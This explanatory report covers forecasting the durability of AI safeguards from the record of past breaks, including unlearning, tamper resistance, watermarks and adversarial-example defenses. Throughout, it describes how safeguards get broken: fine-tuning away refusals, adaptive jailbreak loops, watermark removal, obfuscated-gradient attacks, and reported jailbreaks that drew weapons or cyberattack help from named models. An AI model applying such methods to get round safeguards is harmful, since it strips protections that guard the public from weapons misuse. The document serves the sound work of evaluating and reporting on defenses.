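# Estimating how long an unbroken AI safeguard will last from the record of earlier ones

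## Safeguards, attackers and forecasting from past cases

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant either to keep people from misusing an AI model or to ensure that the model's output is marked. Companies and academic groups usually publish a safeguard with test results in which the known attacks fail. Suppose a developer does this in January and releases a language model that depends on the safeguard to withhold help with biological weapons. A year later, nobody has reported a break, meaning a demonstration that the safeguard fails to do what the developer claimed under the conditions the developer claimed. The developer now calls the safeguard robust, and customers and regulators have to decide how far to trust that claim.

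A year without a reported break is some evidence that a safeguard is strong, but it could also mean that few capable people tried to break it, or that someone succeeded and told nobody. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe robustness as a "negative goal" because a defense is effective only if no attack can get past it, and a list of failed attacks cannot establish that. They also show that ordinary testing reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker can search for the failing case directly instead of sampling at random.

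A forecaster can judge a safeguard by studying its design for what could go wrong, or by looking at how long similar safeguards lasted. The second method requires knowing what the safeguards do and what attackers can do to them.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts gradually. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Teaching a model to refuse does not erase what it learned earlier, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that slight changes to the weights can remove the refusal behavior. Unlearning, tamper resistance and representation-level training are all attempts to change more in the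 model than its refusals.

**Unlearning** changes a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or abilities. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of material the model should still handle well, then trains the model to do worse on the first while keeping its performance on the second steady. Researchers often check the result with the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. After successful unlearning, the model should score about as well as someone guessing. The aim is that a user who gets around the model's refusals still won't get useful information. Developers can also filter out dangerous texts before training, so that the model never learns them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,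 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats filtering as a separate technique and observes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

A safeguard has **tamper resistance** if it survives changes that others make to the model's weights. One training method for this, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), first makes the model unlearn hazardous material. It then simulates the fine-tuning an attacker would use to restore that knowledge, measures how well the attack works, and adjusts the starting weights to make the same fine-tuning less effective. TAR's developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

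Qi and colleagues compare a claim of this sort to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean the safe is impossible to open. Casper and colleagues think tamper resistance can only delay an attacker, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They also doubt that the delay is long. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data could be a further obstacle.

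**Representation-level safeguards** are trained into a model to disrupt or redirect its internal activity when a request is harmful. Each layer of the model turns the text of a request into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Representation Noising, or RepNoise, pushes the representations of harmful questions toward random noise in every layer to try to remove the harmful information. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after hostile fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. The broader hope is that such training will respond to the substance of a request, so that clever rewording won't help an attacker.

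These labels overlap, so a past case can fit more than one group. TAR, for example, counts as unlearning by its aim and as representation-level by its mechanism, because its unlearning stage also pushes representations of hazardous material toward noise. Its developers claim tamper resistance for it as well.

**Watermarks** are hidden statistical patterns in generated content that a key holder can detect. A language model writes by picking one word or word fragment at a time, and at many points several choices would do equally well. In a widely studied design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half afresh at each point, and the software tilts the choice toward one half. Readers notice little or nothing, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favored halves. In 200 words of text without a watermark, about 100 will, and a count of 140 or more would arise by chance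 less than once in ten million such texts. Image watermarks work similarly, with the pattern spread across the picture. Watermarks don't prevent a model from producing harmful material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes their benefit as attribution after the fact, which makes the people who generate content less anonymous by connecting it to its source.

### Open-weight and hosted models

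The attacks available to an outsider depend on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users can reach it only through those servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, change and keep. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open release as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward.

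In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues record as having more than 3 million downloads a month.

Hosting also lets a developer surround the model with other defenses, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for abuse and checks on customers' identities. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters out, so the protection has to be in the weights. Watermarks face the same difficulty. A host can add a watermark as the model generates text, but local users can run the model without the watermarking software. Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning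 or direct editing may remove it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that an attacker who can modify the model is strictly more powerful than one who can only choose its input, since the first can do everything the second can.

A year without a break means different things for hosted and open-weight models. Developers often patch hosted models when someone reports a new attack, and Rando and colleagues complain that silent updates leave researchers unsure which version they tested. A hosted model's lack of reported breaks may be due as much to repairs as to its original design. Developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so attackers can work on the same version all year, possibly in private. If they succeed, the developer can publish a better version,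 but nobody has to switch to it.

### Attackers who choose their method last

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to try a fixed set of prompts that worked against earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead designs the method with knowledge of the particular defense. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes how an attacker learns which parts of a defense are strong and which are weak by studying each reply before writing the next prompt. A second language model can do the reading and revising. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) finds the same loop in most adaptive attacks on language models. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising and updates the method for the next round. Attackers can run this loop by hand or automate it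 to run at scale.

The attacker's advantage comes from moving second. A developer must settle on a design before releasing it, and that design has to withstand methods nobody has invented yet. The attacker can study the finished design and choose a method to suit it, and needs only one that works. Keeping the design secret is a poor remedy. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, formulated in 1883, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues allow for a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A watermark key is a likely example.

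Success against older attacks is weak evidence that a new safeguard will last, because researchers tuned those attacks to defenses that already existed. A new design may block the standard attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, which someone could then exploit with a different attack.

Researchers summarize their tests with an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds. These two shares can differ widely. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards around half of the time when they have 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be slightly under 7%, so a developer could quote 7% and a critic 50% for the same system. Real attempts are not independent, since an adaptive attacker learns from the early ones.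 The rate also depends on who judges success. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless.

### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave forecasting from similar cases its modern form. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished evidence about the case at hand from evidence about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are evidence about the case, while the sales figures of other novels are base-rate data. They called forecasting from the details of the case the "internal" approach and forecasting from similar cases the "external" approach, and argued that people rely mainly on the details, even when these are scanty and unreliable. The usual terms today, inside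 view and outside view, came later; Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the term "inside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

Forecasts based on the details of the case at hand tend to be optimistic because people underestimate how small risks add up. A building opens on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Similarly, if a safeguard's designers consider 20 lines of attack and give each a 5% chance of working, each attack looks unlikely to succeed. But if the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, not counting attacks the designers didn't think of.

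*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own experience of this. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need another 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, then tried to recall how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert had shared the team's optimistic estimate despite already knowing how those other teams had fared.

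Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for construction budgets. The forecaster picks a reference class, which is a group of comparable past cases, finds how their outcomes varied, and places the new project in that distribution. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Its class for roads held 172 completed projects, 80% of which had overrun their budgets by no more than 32%. Planners of a £100 million motorway who would accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore budget £132 million, whatever the motorway's design.

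Edinburgh's tram project was an early test. The promoter of one line had added 25% to its base cost for contingencies and optimism, whereas the rail class implied adding 57% at the same one-in-five risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the project's eventual overrun at 52% in real terms. These percentages are based on different budgets, so the comparison is rough, but the figure from the rail class was much closer than the promoter's.

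The same steps give a first estimate for the safeguard that nobody broke for a year. In an invented reference class of 40 earlier safeguards that all drew similar attention, attackers broke 24 in the first year and 8 in the second, and 8 survived both. The base rate, the share of the class in which the event happened, is 32 out of 40 over two years, so a new safeguard has a 20% chance of lasting that long. Of the 16 safeguards that survived the first year, half also survived the second. Surviving the first year therefore raises a safeguard's chance of reaching two years from 20% to 50%, a large increase but hardly enough to justify calling it "robust."

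Such a forecast can still take the safeguard's design into account. Kahneman and Tversky recommended a figure between the average for the class and one's impression of the case, and closer to the average where impressions have been poor predictors. Flyvbjerg and Budzier are stricter, warning that adjustments without objective evidence reintroduce optimism. For a safeguard, the results of a long independent attack by well-funded experts would count as objective evidence, but the designers' confidence would not. Flyvbjerg also found that planners competing for money understate costs on purpose, and a company that wants to release a model has a similar motive to overstate how well it is protected.

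The method's advocates concede that it has weak points. A reference class must be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and new technologies have few close precedents. People disagree about which earlier defenses belong in the class for a new AI safeguard. Past cases also cannot reveal an outcome unlike any of them. Every finished road has a final cost, but a safeguard's failure enters the record only after somebody has attacked it, succeeded and said so. If attackers had mostly ignored the safeguards in the class, the next one would look far safer than it is.

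## Stating what would count as a break and when the clock starts

A forecaster who counts 32 of 40 earlier safeguards as broken needs a rule for what counts as a break and a start date for measuring how long each safeguard lasted. A stricter or more lenient rule could give a very different total. The rule depends on what each developer claimed, because a safeguard breaks only if it fails to do what its developer said it would.

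A claim is specific enough to test if it states the attacker's access and budget, what the attacker must fail to do, and how to measure that failure. For example, a developer could claim that someone who downloads the weights and spends up to $1,000 on fine-tuning cannot raise the model's score on a named biology test above 35%, and an outsider could prove that wrong. "This model resists tampering" is too vague to test because it specifies none of these conditions. A claim about a watermark must also limit how much the attacker may damage the text, since anyone can remove a watermark by rewriting every sentence.

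Qi and colleagues chose to study RepNoise and TAR partly because their developers had clearly described the attacker and the conditions for failure. The developers of both safeguards claimed resistance only to fine-tuning. An attacker who holds the weights can also prune the model, deleting some of its internal connections. If pruning brought the harmful answers back, both claims would still be true, but a company that had released the model would have lost its protection. A forecaster advising that company should therefore write the claim to cover everything the release depends on, even if the safeguard's designers promised less.

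Whether a safeguard counts as broken also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Qi and colleagues reran the published test of RepNoise five times with the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples, whereas the original test had involved no randomness. They found that a different random order could be enough to make the defense fail, and the same was true of TAR. Attackers can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best result, so the average result understates what they can achieve.

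### Full and partial breaks

Suppose a model scores 64% on hazardous-knowledge questions with four options each. Unlearning lowers the score to 27%, close to the 25% that guessing would earn. An attacker then fine-tunes the model and the score rises to 45%. Unlearning had removed 37 points and the attack has recovered 18 of them, or about 49%. Three reasonable thresholds lead to three verdicts:

| Threshold for a break | Score needed | Verdict at 45% |
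|---|---|---|
| A rise of 5 points over the unlearned model | 32% | Broken |
| Recovery of half the lost points | 45.5% | Too close to call |
| A return to within 5 points of the original score | 59% | Not broken |

The lowest threshold suits a developer who claimed that the knowledge was gone, because a clear rise in the score shows that some of it was still there or was easy to restore. The highest suits someone who wants to know whether the attacker has the original model back. The attack falls half a point short of the middle threshold, but the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.6 points, so a second test could easily reverse that result. A small change of definition could also reverse it. If scores are measured from the level of guessing, the attack passes the halfway mark, because the attacked model scores 20 points above guessing, which is 51% of the original model's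 39.

A full break removes all the protection a safeguard gave, and a partial break removes some of it. The attack in the example is a partial break, and a record that lists it only as "broken" or "unbroken" loses most of the information. It is better to record all three scores so that others can apply their own threshold. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* takes this kind of graded approach to jailbreaks, measuring the "Resilience Gap" between a model's safety performance in normal use and under attack. A survival estimate still needs a yes-or-no event, so the forecaster should fix the threshold before seeing the results.

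Ideally the threshold would mark the point where the model becomes useful to someone building a weapon. Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to that. Qi and colleagues observed that accuracy on WMDP questions sometimes did not correlate with whether a model had truly unlearned certain kinds of weapons knowledge.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and cheaper attacks

A partial break of a hosted model usually means that an attack works on some harmful requests but not others. A universal jailbreak is one technique that gets a model to comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse, while a narrow jailbreak works on only one task or a few. The AI company Anthropic reported that internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model and that none had yet found a universal jailbreak. That statement would still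 be true however many narrow jailbreaks were found.

Some successful attacks don't unlock anything harmful. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. Anthropic set them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets an answer to one of those requests has bypassed a classifier but gained nothing the company needed to withhold.

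Developers and attackers can disagree about what counts as a break. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate one. The company argued that the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, whereas a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is defensible, but it carries more weight if a developer publishes it before anyone claims to have met it.

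The cost of an attack can also fall without causing a break. Suppose a developer claims that jailbreaking its model costs at least $10,000. If a new method cuts the cost from $50,000 to $12,000, the claim still holds. A later method that cuts it to $9,000 breaks the claim, although it saves attackers far less money than the first did. A forecaster who records only the break will miss the earlier drop in cost, which was a warning.

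*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organization FAR.AI, compares models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, cited a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Both results can be true, because a model can withstand one team's methods and budget and fail against another's. But a record that omitted the methods and budgets would list GPT-5.6 Sol as both broken and unbroken.

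A claim about an attack success rate likewise has to include the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, after a US government order had led it to suspend Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The level depends on four axes:

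- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only a single software vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

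The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given attackers something new. A jailbreak that did the same today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

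The jailbreak that led to the suspension raised the same issue. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could reproduce the behavior. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes the security executive Katie Moussouris, who had seen a copy of the findings and said they involved prompts designed to support defensive work. If these accounts are right, the jailbreak added little capability, even if it got past a safeguard.

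The record therefore needs to list severity and survival separately. A forecaster might count only jailbreaks that reach CJS-3, but would then have to grade each one against the tools available when it happened. Regrading old cases by today's tools would remove past breaks from the count and make earlier safeguards look more durable than they were. Discoverability is also a problem, because the same failure can score lower if its finder keeps quiet. The lower score makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard held.

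Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four axes a reasonable start but objects that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model with control over a company's production systems. The newsletter compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and the US government has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for its agencies.

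The critics also complain that the companies being graded control the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want equivalents for other dangers, but they point out that developers have a reason to understate jailbreaks of their own models. They want independent experts to hear appeals. The think tank CNAS (2026) had already recommended in June that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks and assess their severity itself. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the complaint applies to its proposal too.

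### When the clock starts

Suppose researchers publish a safeguard in January 2025 and release a protected model's weights that July. A company builds the model into a product in January 2026. The first serious outside attack begins in October 2026 and succeeds in December. The safeguard lasted 23 months if the clock starts at publication, 17 if it starts at the release of the weights, 11 if it starts at deployment, and 2 if it starts when the attack began.

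The paper's date is the easiest to find, but counting from it can include months when outsiders had nothing to attack. They could start once the code or weights were released. Deployment matters because it gives attackers something to gain, though it may come after much testing. Fable 5, for example, faced much of its thousands of hours of attack before its launch.

Starting the clock at the first serious attempt seems fairest, since it leaves out the time when nobody was trying to break the safeguard. But researchers have little reason to publish failed attacks, so the first attempt on record is often the one that succeeded. Many broken safeguards would then appear to have failed immediately, and those that withstood only unpublished attacks would have no starting date.

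For most purposes, the clock should start when outsiders first get the access that attackers are assumed to have in the claim. For tamper resistance, that is when the weights are released, and for a hosted model, it is when public access opens. The forecaster should use the same rule for every case in the reference class and keep the other dates on file. Survival times measured from publication cannot give the odds for a safeguard measured from deployment.

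Updates make it harder to decide when the clock starts. Resilient Cyber reports that after the Fable 5 incident Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Counting from the original launch would credit the new classifier with time before it was in use. Counting only from the relaunch and dropping the earlier version would leave the reported bypass out of the record. Listing the two versions as separate cases avoids both errors. Open-weight safeguards are updated too. TAR's developers released a second version and asked Qi and colleagues to report results for it.

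### Censored lifetimes and hidden breaks

If a safeguard has gone unbroken for 14 months, we know only that its lifetime is longer than 14 months. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, because they know only the minimum time those patients will survive.

Suppose a class contains three safeguards that broke after 2, 4 and 9 months and two that remain unbroken at 6 and 20 months. The broken ones lasted 5 months on average, but that average leaves out the most durable cases. Counting the current ages of the other two as their lifetimes raises the average to 8.2 months, which is still too low because neither has failed yet. Assuming they will never fail makes the estimate too high. The correct method counts each unbroken safeguard as having survived to its present age and assumes nothing about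 what happens afterward.

This works only if the safeguard really is unbroken. Some breaks stay secret because the people who found them profit from secrecy. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Other breaks stay secret because of contracts: Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but forbid participants to disclose their findings without permission. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

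Developers may also ignore a report. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. His article about the break appeared in August 2026. A forecaster who dated the break by the article's publication would add ten months to their estimate of the safeguard's life.

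If attackers had secretly broken two of the eight survivors in the invented class of 40, the true two-year survival rate would be 15%, not the estimated 20%. Exaggerated jailbreak claims make the estimate too low, as does publishing only successful attacks if the forecaster counts breaks per attempt.

The distortion also varies by subject. Anthropic's program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement and allows publication once the timing is agreed, while its program for weapons-related jailbreaks is closed. Even if the two sets of safeguards failed equally often, the public record would probably show more breaks in cybersecurity than in biology.

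## Collecting the record of defenses for image classifiers and language models

The longest public record of broken defenses is for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. In 2013, researchers showed that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example. Academics then proposed dozens of defenses, and other academics attacked them under the same limits on how much an attacker could change a picture. Unpublished breaks are probably a smaller problem here than for commercial AI models. Hardly anyone relied on these defenses for real security, so an attacker gained more by publishing a break than by keeping it secret.

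Most attacks on a classifier use its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to increase the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times, while keeping the total change to each pixel within an agreed limit. For small color pictures, a common limit lets each color value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy under attack is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

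### Defensive distillation and the first detectors

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (November 2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training two classifiers in sequence. The first learns from ordinary labels. The second learns from the first one's probabilities, which might rate a handwritten digit as 80% likely to be a 7 and 20% likely to be a 1. Both train at a high "temperature," a setting that evens out the probabilities, and the second then runs at normal temperature. The researchers reported that this cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures of ten kinds of object.

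Defensive distillation lasted eight months. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified the attack that the defense's developers had used and fooled the distilled classifier on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack fooled an ordinary classifier on 86%. The comparison is rough because they had tuned the attack for distilled classifiers, but they found no sign that distillation helped.

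The pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the original attack was bad at finding them. It gave equal weight to every change in the classifier's internal scores, including changes too small to affect the final answer. Training at a temperature of 100 made those scores roughly 80 times larger, which made this flaw much worse. Dividing the scores by 100 removed most of the problem.

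That same month, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that their defense also stopped a second existing attack. This result was compatible with the break, because nobody had designed the second attack for distillation either. In August, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded every time against both distilled and ordinary classifiers. Papernot and McDaniel's *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) conceded that attackers could now evade the original method and proposed a variant.

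Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labeling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten such methods from the first seven papers released on the subject. Six of the ten performed much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

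The developers had mostly tested their detectors with weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Another method relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial pictures that appeared on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The difference arose because the borders of MNIST images are almost always blank, and attacks tended to leave faint marks there.

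The most successful detector ran each picture through the classifier many times, switching off random parts of the network, and rejected pictures on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner fooled it 98% of the time but had to alter CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much as before. Although people still couldn't see the changes, Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

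For seven of the ten methods, the developers did not release their code even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detectors from the published descriptions. A rebuilt detector might be weaker than the original, so these results are a little less certain than later ones.

### Conference defenses in 2018 and 2020

A break study is most useful to a forecaster if it covers every defense in a group instead of selected targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) came close to this. It covered the defenses accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading venue, if their developers claimed the defenses could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. It left out any with a mathematical proof of security.

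Nine defenses met these conditions. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partly, and could not disprove the claims made for the other two. Their paper appeared in February 2018, after ICLR had accepted the defenses but before the conference met. Expert reviewers had found the work sound, but their approval gave little assurance that a defense would last even until the conference.

Seven of the nine defenses, or 78%, were broken. That count excludes two defenses with proofs, and including them as unbroken lowers the share to 7 of 11, or 64%. It also excludes a defense whose developers claimed only that it would withstand attackers who could not see inside the classifier.

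All seven broken defenses shared an error that Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. The defenses disrupted the calculation that attackers use to find adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. Some added a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others altered each picture at random, so a gradient from one run was unreliable on the next. A third group passed the picture through a long chain of calculations that made the gradient too small or too large to use. The researchers got around these obstacles by substituting a smooth approximation for the added step, averaging over many random runs, or restating the problem to remove the long chain.

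One team defended its image classifier by randomly resizing and padding every picture. The team considered an attack that would account for many more of the random variations, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Developers responded by testing their own defenses harder. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of developers who tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had helped, they chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences. For variety, they took only one when two defenses used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. They reported on every defense they had initially chosen, so they did not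 drop any that withstood their attacks.

All thirteen defenses did worse than their developers had reported. The developers of twelve of them replied and confirmed the results. The table gives some of the larger and smaller drops from both studies.

| Defense | Year of break study | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
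| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 2020 | 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The test images and the limits on attackers differ from row to row, so the figures are best compared within a row. Some of the remaining accuracy also came from sources other than the listed defense. For example, the classifier used with Mixup inference had already been trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) and kept 42.5% accuracy without Mixup. With Mixup, it kept 43.9% under the new attack, so Mixup added almost nothing.

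The 2020 developers had usually tried an adaptive attack but had run it badly. Many reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense and barely changed it. Others stopped too soon or gave the attack a poorly chosen goal. Ensemble diversity, for example, trains several classifiers to make different mistakes, and its developers had run their main attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues made each step three times larger, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 to 10%. Three repetitions brought it to 7%, so most of the drop came from running a standard attack properly. Adding a different kind of attack eventually brought accuracy to zero.

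Asymmetrical adversarial training was a harder target. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and at first expected the defense to hold. They then noticed that the attack the developers had tested it with used some of its limited pixel changes on a goal that didn't help it succeed. Correcting this lowered the defense's accuracy under attack from 55% to 37%, and adding more steps and repetitions made little difference. Experts can overestimate a defense before they attack it, even when they have examined it closely.

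No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defenses, although every attack used methods that were already well known. A developer could not have found these weaknesses by running a standard set of tests.

### What survived

Both defenses that held in 2018 rely on adversarial training. In the stronger version, from Aleksander Madry's team, a program attacks the classifier throughout its training. For each picture, the program searches within the limit for the change that causes the largest error, and training then adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce that error. As the classifier improves, the program has to find new changes.

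Madry's classifier kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each color value by about 8 out of 255. The claim made for it held up, but attacks could still push its accuracy far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary classifier reaches on unaltered pictures. The other unbroken defense kept only 15% accuracy under a limit half as large, and it counts as unbroken because its developers had claimed just 16%.

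Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A classifier that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail if the attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Athalye and colleagues added that other researchers had found adversarial training hard to apply to ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs.

The attack used in training must be strong as well. Thermometer encoding converts each color value into a row of ones and zeros. A classifier that used it was trained against a fairly weak attack and ended up with 30% accuracy, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

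Certified defenses come with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. In randomized smoothing, a well-known example, the software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and returns the label that most copies receive. A slight change to the picture shifts the vote only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The stated size equals the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by a number that grows with the majority and is 1.28 for a 90% majority. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, no change smaller than 0.32 can alter an answer with a 90% majority.

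That distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and an attacker who changes each one by 8 out of 255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.74. The guarantee in the example covers less than a fifth of that distance. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to label correctly.

A correct proof rules out the attacks it covers, but an attacker can still make a change it doesn't cover, such as rotating the picture or altering it by a larger amount. The label can also be wrong, since the guarantee is only that small changes won't alter it. Because the software estimates the majority from a sample of noisy copies, there is also a small chance that the guarantee itself is wrong.

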